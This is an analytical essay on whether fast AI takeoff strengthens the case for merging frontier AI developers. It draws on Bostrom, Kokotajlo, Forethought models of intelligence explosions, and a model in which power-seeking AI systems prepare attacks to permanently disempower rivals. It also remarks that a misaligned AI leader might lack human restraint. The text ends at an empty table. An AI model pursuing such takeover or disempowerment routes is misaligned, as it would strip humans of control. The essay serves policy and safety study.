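# Takeoff speed and the case for consolidating frontier AI development

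## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many people who study the risks of advanced AI see competition among these companies as part of the danger, because a company that pauses to make a model safe can fall behind one that doesn't. One proposed remedy is consolidation, which means bringing several frontier developers into one project by merger, by government order or by pooling their computing power. A single project would have fewer rivals and so more time for safety work, but it would also hold a great deal of power. How much that power should count against consolidation may depend on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

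### Proposals for a single project

Most proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a stricter definition in *An international project to develop AGI*. There, AGI means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts can.

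The best-known proposal is to put frontier development under one federal effort, a national "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on this model in 2024, with the aim of reaching AGI first rather than gaining time for safety. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Ackerman (2026) makes a related demand for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a technology he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. A government could nationalise five laboratories and leave them competing, but as their owner it could also merge them by its own decision.

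Forethought describes its international project in far more detail. The project copies Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip supply chain depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside it. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 floating-point operations, a measure of the computation used in training. A member could train a model above that threshold only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that the model does not gain the ability to automate AI research.

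The US would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds, so the US could block them but not pass them alone. An explicit goal is a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, because a developer without competitors could slow down at the most dangerous stage. Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months each could be very valuable.

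The OpenAI charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

It is now unclear whether OpenAI still stands by this pledge. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five new principles for OpenAI, the company he runs, and left the pledge out. He wrote only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet OpenAI's website still carried the charter, including the pledge, on 24 June 2026, two months after the new principles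 appeared. The company's later statements are less supportive of consolidation. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, defends competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power and proposes shared safety standards. Even if the pledge still holds in full, it would bind OpenAI only if the company had fallen behind a project that it accepted as safety-minded, and the charter names no outside judge of either condition.

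### How many developers, and has anyone moved to merge them?

According to the newsletter essay *Incumbent Advantage*, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Nvidia mainly sells chips, which leaves about five American frontier developers. China has several more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the best American models are around seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

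By the end of November 2026, neither the companies nor any government had announced a plan to merge them. Trump told TIME that he "might" have the government take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had earlier discussed a stake of 5%. Trump's model was the government's stake of about 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat, so similar stakes in two developers would not put them under one management. Several developers have also committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). That is very different from pooling computing power to train one frontier model.

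The companies have sought permission to coordinate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research catches up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, criticized the idea, saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic,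 OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down.

If separate companies meet this much resistance when they talk about their pace, a voluntary merger would presumably meet more. There also seems to be little interest in one. Altman said in September that no single country or laboratory should accumulate outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A pacing agreement might buy time for safety, but it isn't consolidation because the developers stay separate. The same is true of the kind of treaty that Finke studies, in which states cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model.

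### Takeoff, decisive advantage and two threat models

A fast takeoff lasts from weeks to about a year, and a slow takeoff lasts several years or decades. The usual route to a fast takeoff is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over improving AI software and each improvement speeds up the next, without more or better chips.

Faster AI progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. A calendar lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A capability gap is the amount of progress between them, measured in years of progress at the recent normal rate. At that rate, a three-month calendar lead is a three-month capability gap. If AI progress runs ten times faster, the same calendar lead is a capability gap of two and a half years. A decisive advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage",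 is a lead in technology and resources large enough to dominate the rest of the world.

Most of the disagreement about whether consolidation would help comes from two threat models. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control from humans. People who fear this most tend to worry that a developer will rush, so consolidation appeals to them as a way to remove the time pressure. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This can happen without anyone seizing power or any AI system rebelling. The concern is that ordinary people may have no leverage left once others no longer need their work, and handing frontier AI to one project does not obviously help with that.

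Power concentration is a separate danger from both. Humans are still in charge, but very few of them control advanced AI and what it makes possible. A small group may also take control and then lose it to its own AI systems.

### What it means for AI to be concentrated

Takeoff speed and concentration need separate terms here, because the argument is that speed produces concentration. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested replacing the contrast between fast and slow takeoff with one between concentrated takeoff, inside one organisation in one country, and distributed takeoff across many. Using a single scale for both would hide the argument's main claim. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, quotes Ngo's suggestion, finds the word "concentrated" too vague, and separates three senses of it.

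Development is concentrated when a few actors produce most of the frontier models, measured by their share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Provision is concentrated when a few firms host the models and sell access to them. Provision could be spread out even if development is concentrated, because a handful of developers could license their models to many independent hosts. Control is concentrated when few people decide what AI systems do. It could range from the US president controlling every major system to billions of users setting their own systems to their own tasks. In October 2024, Barnett saw clear signs of concentration in development and moderately strong signs in provision, but considered control still diffuse.

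Consolidation directly affects only the development of AI, but the danger lies in who controls it. Anyone who argues that a merger would lead to a dictatorship therefore needs to explain how. A reader who replied to Barnett argued that whoever has the hardware and the models can cut everyone else off, and during takeoff probably would. Barnett answered that a host depends on its customers. Amazon owns the servers it rents out, but it cannot use them all itself, and it leaves customers wide discretion over what they run. Contracts and law could protect users of AI in the same way. He conceded that control might prove less diffuse than it looked, for instance if a government could nationalise AI whenever it chose.

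His answer is much stronger for a slow takeoff than for a fast one. Losing customers hurts a company over quarters and years, so a developer that expects a decisive advantage within months may not care. Consolidation also weakens the answer, because customers of a single project have no competitor to turn to. Barnett's distinction is still useful, because a merged project that had to let many firms adapt and sell its models would concentrate all of the development but only part of the control.

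### The premises

In words, the argument runs as follows.

1. Consolidation gives the merged project more time for safety work than its members would have as competitors.
2. The main cost of consolidation is the power concentration that it adds.
3. In a fast takeoff, the leading developer gains a decisive advantage whether or not the developers have merged.
4. In a slow takeoff, separate developers stay close enough to one another that none of them gains a decisive advantage.
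5. At either speed, consolidation leaves one project in command of frontier AI.

It follows that the case for consolidation is stronger if takeoff is fast than if it is slow. The main drawback of consolidation is the concentration it adds. It adds little in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one the merger itself creates the concentration.

The word "comparatively" matters in both conclusions because the premises rank the two cases without settling whether developers should merge in either. The premises do not specify how much the extra time improves safety, or whether it does so equally at each speed. Premise 5 also needs a qualification, because a merger of the American developers leaves out the Chinese ones, and the merged project controls frontier AI only to the extent that the Chinese developers cannot keep up.

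Premise 2 is the easiest step to get wrong. Added concentration is the power concentration expected with consolidation minus the power concentration expected without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a fast takeoff a small group ends up with unchecked control 80% of the time if the developers stay separate and 85% of the time if they merge, and that in a slow takeoff the figures are 15% and 50%. The risk is higher in the fast takeoff either way, but merging adds only 5 percentage points there, compared with 35 in the slow one. Someone who looked only at the totals would oppose consolidation most strongly in the fast takeoff, where preventing it would reduce the risk least.

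Added concentration can even be negative. A note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and that this makes development by a coalition of democracies more desirable. If one company or country would otherwise end up with everything, a project would spread power by requiring a two-thirds vote for major decisions, which a national Manhattan Project would not do.

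The closest published statement of the argument is a passage by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They write that consolidation would add less to the concentration of power if power would concentrate significantly even with several projects. This is premise 2, with the right baseline. They do not draw separate conclusions for fast and slow takeoff. Their low-confidence best guess is that consolidation would probably do net harm because it would concentrate power.

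In a footnote to the proposal for an international project, another Forethought text, the author reports growing more hesitant about the idea, partly because a software intelligence explosion now seems more likely to be "relatively muted". The argument predicts that such a change in beliefs about speed would shift views on consolidation in this direction. However, the footnote does not mention added concentration, and it gives a second reason, that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend).

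Davidson and Hadshar also discuss the idea behind premise 3, which they accept only in part. They agree that AI which improves itself could give the leading project a decisive advantage, and with it all power, whether or not projects merge. They say this risk worries them greatly. But they think that outside oversight, cheap access to near-frontier models and a duty to sell somewhat weaker models to rivals could reduce the risk to very low levels if governments implemented them well. If they are right, several developers could still have real power after a fast takeoff, and a merger beforehand would concentrate power a good deal more after all.

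## How a lead over rivals becomes decisive power

According to premises 3 and 4, takeoff speed determines whether one developer gets far ahead of the rest. The standard source is *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom asks whether an explosion in machine intelligence would put a single project in charge of the world. He starts by comparing the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff is shorter than the head start, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. If it is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time, and none gets far enough ahead to dominate.

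### Bostrom's frontrunner

To gauge likely head starts, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The slower country trailed by about 49 months on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on the intercontinental missile and 60 on the missile with several independently aimed warheads. Most of these gaps are longer than what he calls a fast takeoff (hours to weeks), and all are shorter than a slow one (many years or decades). He therefore thinks two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at once, while several are highly likely to go through a slow one together. With a takeoff of intermediate speed, there could be one project or several.

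The consolidation argument counts a takeoff as fast if it lasts up to about a year, and most of those durations fall in that middle range. Bostrom's comparison doesn't establish premise 3 for a takeoff of ten months.

He also supports the premise by arguing that two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability, if progress is slow at first and then speeds up. Suppose each takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before the follower. An AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover.

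Bostrom's growth model gives an idea of how far apart that could leave them. In one illustration, an AI's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within about 18 months of the crossover the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was there. If two projects follow this curve six months apart, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower when the leader reaches the crossover. When the leader has grown a thousandfold from there, the follower is at slightly less than four times the crossover level, so the ratio is about 260, although the follower is still six months behind. If capability had kept doubling every 18 months, the ratio would have stayed at 1.26, so on this model the leader pulls away in relative terms only if the doubling time shortens. Bostrom offers the curve only as an illustration, and he expects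 real growth to slow as it nears physical limits.

All of this assumes the follower can't simply copy the leader. Bostrom says imitation, expropriation, taxation and antitrust action could hold a frontrunner back. But he doesn't expect imitation to get easier as the gap widens, because a follower that has fallen too far behind may not be able to use what it learns, and a strong enough leader could stop leaks or sabotage its rivals.

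The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more sceptical. In a dissent included in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's chapter, he points out that new technologies usually spread. A small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it normally earns more by selling its technology than by keeping it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump, so the objection is weaker against a large developer than against a small team, and weaker still against several large developers that have merged.

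Grace adds that a very capable AI need not give anyone a strategic advantage. A company could sell versions of its AI to many organisations, which would each adapt them to their own goals. Control would then be spread among those organisations even though development was concentrated, and Bostrom's comparison of times applies only to development.

### Kokotajlo's case for a winner in a slow takeoff

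Christiano has said he expects the future to be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project would get a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the forecast but argued that this conclusion doesn't follow from it. If he is right, premise 4 is doubtful.

Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and modern planes could shoot down planes three decades older until they ran out of ammunition. No country ever had a 30-year lead over all the others, so the great powers kept one another in check. But if progress runs 10 times faster, 30 years of it fit into 3 years, and if it runs 100 times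 faster, they fit into less than four months. Leads of that length are common among technology projects. Kokotajlo put the chance that some single project could take over the world in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

The 30-year figure is the weakest part of this argument. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and his examples are great powers with their own armies and large economies, which a company 30 years ahead in one technology would not have. He could answer that a company can control a country without fighting it, and he later argued that one might take over the US government through technologically enhanced lobbying and activism. That is possible, but it is a different route to power, and the fleets of 1860 are little evidence of how long a lead it would require.

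Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could get and keep a lead. Each project publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers, and can use only public ideas and its own hoard. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has access to the most ideas, even if all the others together discover more. If having more ideas also speeds up research, its advantage in ideas grows.

He then argued that an AI project would keep its secrets for long enough. Humans would still work in ordinary companies and governments, so he didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up 10 to 100 times along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it was trying to seal off an entire economy for decades, whereas an AI project is a single organisation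 that would need to keep its secrets for a few years.

Hoarding also costs money. He argued that patient investors could cover this, since DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing about a billion dollars a year. This may not work in a very fast-growing economy. Competitors that sell their technology could reinvest the proceeds, and an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be too poor the next. But a developer may be able to avoid choosing between hoarding and selling by selling the use of a model while keeping the means to build it secret.

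In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. He equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but at his assumed speedup of 10 to 100 times, the correct figure is 5 to 50 years. The lead then reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times faster, so his scenario works only in the upper part of his range.

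### Why a lead can shrink by itself

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his own argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he writes that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. The first corresponds to the capability gap and the second to the calendar lead, and one can grow while the other shrinks.

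Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas to itself, so each one's progress depends only on its own ideas. The leader has more ideas, so it discovers more, and the capability gap grows. But the follower goes through the same stages at the same pace, just later, so the leader's head start in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo's review compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

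Now suppose that most new ideas are public. In an invented example, the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. Research then becomes ten times faster, mostly because of published work that both can use, and the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year. Even if the capability gap has doubled to 200 ideas by then, the follower can close it in about ten weeks instead of a year. To stay a full year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the follower lacks.

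This overturned the original argument, as the review states. If the leading project produces only a small part of general progress, holding a 3-year lead through a slow takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He does not derive the 30% figure, but the share matters because the leader keeps its lead in calendar time only to the extent that its speed comes from its own work.

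Premise 4 therefore depends on diffusion as well as on a slow takeoff. In a slow takeoff, developers stay close together if they publish, license their work and lose staff to one another. If they all stop sharing what they learn, the leader will pull away in capability even if the takeoff is just as slow. Consolidation also reduces diffusion directly, because a merged project does a larger share of the research and has fewer competitors who might publish what it keeps secret.

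Developers can partly choose how much they share. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considers what would happen if they released more of their code and science. He thinks openness may make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. But it could also tighten the race around the time advanced AI arrives, and a developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down. Consolidation could have the opposite effects, easing the race but making a monopoly more likely. Even full openness would leave the leader some advantage because, as Bostrom notes, copying an idea takes time and effort.

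Leaks may not keep pace with research either. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that if technology accelerates while spying and staff moves stay roughly as fast as they are now, hoarding it becomes easier than in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead.

### Speed times lead

The two measures of a lead are connected by simple arithmetic. Let L be the calendar lead, and let s be the speed at which the follower makes up the distance, as a multiple of the normal rate. Distance is speed multiplied by time, so the capability gap G is

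G = s × L.

If the leader's speed changes during its lead, s is the average. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and began to move at ten times normal speed one month ago. The gap is then equal to 13 months of progress at normal speed, with three from the months before the speedup and ten from the month since. It reaches 40 months only after the leader has moved at the higher speed for four months, so a takeoff that lasts only a few weeks may end before then.

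The formula is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict whether the leader pulls away. That depends on which quantity stays fixed as AI progress speeds up. If each developer speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough to do the research, the calendar lead stays fixed and the gap grows. If public tools speed everyone up at the same time, the gap stays fixed at first and the calendar lead shrinks. The table shows both cases for a four-month lead.

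| Speed of AI progress | Capability gap if the calendar lead stays at 4 months | Calendar lead if the capability gap stays at 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 times normal | 1 year | about 40 days |
| 10 times normal | 3.3 years | about 12 days |
| 30 times normal | 10 years | about 4 days |

Premise 3 holds only if takeoff is close to the one described in the middle column. The right-hand column describes a takeoff that is just as fast but leaves the developers almost level. Real cases would probably fall between the two, because developers use their own unreleased systems as well as whatever is public.

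The ten years at the bottom of the middle column and Kokotajlo's 30 are in different units, so comparing them can't show whether progress at 30 times normal speed is enough. His years measure the technology of whole industrial nations, including the ships, factories and trained crews that came with it. A year in the table is a year of AI progress at the recent rate, and AI that is ten years better does not come with ten years' worth of new factories. Such AI might still be worth more than 30 years of industrial progress if it can design weapons or break into a rival's computers, or less if everything it designs takes years to build. I know of no reliable way to convert one into the other.

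Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years is in calendar time and already accounts for faster progress. A four-month lead is at the bottom of that range, and on his assumptions it would be enough for a decisive advantage if progress were about a hundred times faster than in the industrial era. Multiplying the lead by the speed of progress before comparing it with the range would count the acceleration twice. When a reader of the review asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on ideas rather than clock time, Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

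### How long the leader has to act

The large gaps in the table last only while progress continues. If AI software reaches a ceiling, where further improvement is impossible or extremely slow without new hardware, a follower that can reach the same ceiling will close the gap. The delay between the leader reaching the ceiling and the follower reaching it equals the leader's original lead in calendar time.

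For example, suppose the ceiling lies five years of normal progress above the point where takeoff begins, and each developer moves at 30 times normal speed once its own takeoff starts. The leader reaches the ceiling in two months. A follower four months behind starts its takeoff at month four and reaches the ceiling at month six, so the leader is alone there for four months. At ten times normal speed, each climb would take six months, and the leader would still be alone at the ceiling for four months. A higher speed can widen the capability gap between them, but it doesn't lengthen the leader's time alone at the ceiling.

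To turn a temporary gap into lasting power, the leader must do something within that time which its rivals can't undo after they catch up. It might disable their projects, for instance, or take control of the chips they need. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft paper on whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. Their actors are autonomous AI systems that seek power, but the timing works the same way for a project under human command. The first system prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the second, and the second prepares a defence. There will be a single winner if

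attack time < lag time + defence time.

If the follower is 120 days behind the leader and needs 30 days to prepare a defence, the leader wins if it can attack within 150 days. If the attack takes 200 days, the follower has its defence ready and both survive. The result is very sensitive to these numbers. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and a single winner is practically certain. In another, the averages are 15, 30 and 3, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

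Takeoff time cancels out of the condition because both systems go through a takeoff of the same length before they can attack or defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore conclude that it is causally irrelevant to whether one system ends up alone. This conclusion, which appears to contradict Bostrom directly, holds only if the lag, the attack time and the defence time don't depend on takeoff, and they probably do. A leader that is ten years ahead in capability should be able to prepare an attack faster than one that is four months ahead, and a weaker follower may need longer to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that more advanced systems would attack and defend more quickly. Takeoff speed therefore still matters, but only because it changes what the leader can do in the time it has. The length of the takeoff is a poor guide to the outcome if attack remains slow and defence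 is easy.

They draw on cybersecurity research to judge whether attack or defense is easier. When both sides invest little, the attacker tends to have the advantage because it needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. When both invest more, a defender that can find and repair most of its weaknesses may gain the advantage. They also expect shorter lags when more projects are competing. A merger leaves fewer projects, so on their model it would tend to lengthen the lag and make a single winner more likely.

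The one comparable period in history is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. The monopoly ended with the first Soviet bomb.

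It isn't clear that force would have worked. In the comments on Grace's summary, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A real technological lead can still be too small to use if the leader has only a handful of the new weapons.

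Bostrom also doubts that human organisations would always use such an advantage. They avoid large gambles, follow rules that forbid certain acts, and are often unsure what would happen next. He thinks these restraints might be much weaker in an AI. A short window may therefore be more dangerous when a misaligned AI has the lead than when a cautious government does.

### What public comparisons can show about leads

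The calendar lead matters a great deal, but its size is uncertain. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that a gap of one year was normal for technology projects. Finke more recently assumed that the best American models were about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If that lead held while progress ran at ten times normal speed, it would amount to almost six years of normal progress. However, this estimate compares two countries, and the lead of one American developer over the next could be much shorter.

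One way to measure that second kind of lead is to track how often first place changes hands on a broad index of AI ability, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and how long the typical leader stays there. Frequent changes would be good evidence that developers are close together in the models they let others test, but much weaker evidence about the models they hold back. A company can keep its best system for internal research, release a weaker one, and lose first place on the index while still being ahead. It can also time a release to answer a rival's, in which case the dates reflect commercial strategy as much as technical progress.

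The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, measures how quickly abilities spread beyond the companies that had them first. A short lag would suggest that a leader that keeps releasing its models can't keep their abilities to itself for long. But followers may be catching up partly by studying those releases and training on the models' outputs. A leader that stopped releasing its best systems would deprive followers of that help, so its lead could be longer than a lag measured while such systems were still being released.

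Cyber tests, such as those from the UK's AI Security Institute, are closer than general benchmarks to the attack and defence times in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. They measure a skill that a leader might use against its rivals, so a large gap between American and Chinese models would be worrying even if the same models were close on those benchmarks. A small gap would be reassuring about the models tested. Neither result would show how good a developer's unreleased systems are, or whether success on test tasks carries over to well-defended targets.

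Some groups have held leads of several years in secret. Academic researchers published two of the main methods of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978. Cryptographers in the British government had known both since the early 1970s, but this became public only much later. Someone judging the race in 1975 by the published literature would not have known that anyone was ahead.

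## How fast takeoff might be and who would control its inputs

A lead of a few months becomes a large lead in capability only if AI progress speeds up a great deal. Nobody has seen a speedup that large, so estimates come from models of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Speed also affects who can take part, because a company can make some improvements to AI with only its own chips and code, while others require factories in several countries.

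### The software feedback loop

AI improves through more and better chips or through better software, which here includes training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the tools that let a model act on its own. If AI systems did all the research on software, each improvement would also let the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones. Those researchers would then look for the next improvement, which would probably be harder to find than the last.

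The parameter r measures which of these two effects is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it so far doubles. A doubling of software means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

If r is 2, software doubles twice when total research effort doubles, so the AI workforce becomes four times as large. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work as before, but with four times the workforce it takes half as long. If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, and progress continues at the same rate. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. So progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which makes the change in pace more gradual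 in both cases.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

Davidson and Houlden simulated a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start at the moment when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. From then on the company's computing power stays constant, and it never pauses to check safety or legal risk. Each doubling of software multiplies the time that the next one takes by

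2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here p measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. With their median p of 0.3, each doubling takes about 12% less time than the one before if r is 2.5, but only about 3% less if r is 1.2, their median. They also assume that r falls as software approaches the limits of what is possible, so in the median case progress speeds up slightly for a while and then slows.

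Three inputs do most of the work in the model.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speedup by comparing surveys of AI researchers with a simple economic calculation. Most of their methods suggested that software progress would be 10 to 28 times faster, but they chose a lower median to be cautious.

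Their estimate of r starts from 1.4, a figure for computer vision from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. They raised it to about 4 because better training methods also make models more capable and models improve after training too. Then they lowered it to 1.2 because the company would no longer be adding chips and returns would probably get worse over time. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

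To estimate the room for improvement, they compared AI training with human learning. They guessed that training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matched a human brain, and another 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient after that. They count each tenfold improvement as a year of progress at the recent pace.

A Monte Carlo simulation then ran the model many times with random input values. In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years of progress did. In about 40%, the three years of progress happened within four months. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. Since the model holds computing power constant, three years of overall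 progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

Much of this result comes from the assumed initial speedup. If software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there, the range in the table would give about a 60% chance of three years' progress in one year and a 17% chance of ten years' progress. These are almost the same as in the full simulation, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out over a year. But the feedback loop matters for the most sudden outcomes. At constant speed, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be only about 21%, half the simulated figure.

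These odds assume that a company has fully automated its research and doesn't slow down on purpose, so they aren't the odds of a fast takeoff, let alone of a decisive advantage. Even under those conditions, at three times normal speed, a four-month lead equals only one year of progress at the normal rate. Progress at that speed may count as a fast takeoff without being fast enough for premise 3.

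### Objections to the model

More AI researchers may not help much if they all have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, with diminishing returns. If research instead needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, adding many more researchers would soon stop speeding it up. Daniel Eth and Davidson reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more experiments as software improved.

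This works for experiments that stay the same size, but less well if useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether they do. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier training runs grow. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. This is also a concession from two of the co-authors, Davidson and Eth, who think such an explosion is plausible.

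Training time is a separate constraint, because a frontier model takes about three months to train, which allows only four generations a year. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economic models have underrated this delay. Growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero, but it can still be faster than exponential. Davidson and Houlden don't need infinite growth, because their model has a ceiling. Their results barely changed when they made the simulated company use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. Developers can also keep improving one model after training instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

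Another objection is that the model looks more rigorous than its inputs justify. One critic asked why a learning algorithm better than the brain's should be worth a factor of 3 to 30, rather than 300 or 3 million. The authors replied that the model is only four lines of code and that writing it down lets people replace the assumptions they reject. They conceded that the estimate of 3 to 30 was especially ungrounded and that the range should probably be wider. A wider range would put more weight on explosions much bigger than those they simulated.

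The paper also argues that the numbers are still somewhat informative. Ten years of progress would require software to become about ten billion times more efficient, far beyond any gain on record in machine learning, so r could well fall below 1 before then. That is a reasonable argument for doubting the extreme outcomes, but it can't support a precise percentage. The model is more useful for working out what someone has to believe to expect a very fast takeoff.

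### Three loops and the people who control them

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops besides AI improving software. AI could design better chips, and AI with robots could build more of them. Each loop would probably start after the one before it and add to its effects. The chances in the table apply only after full automation and don't account for regulation or conflict.

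| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
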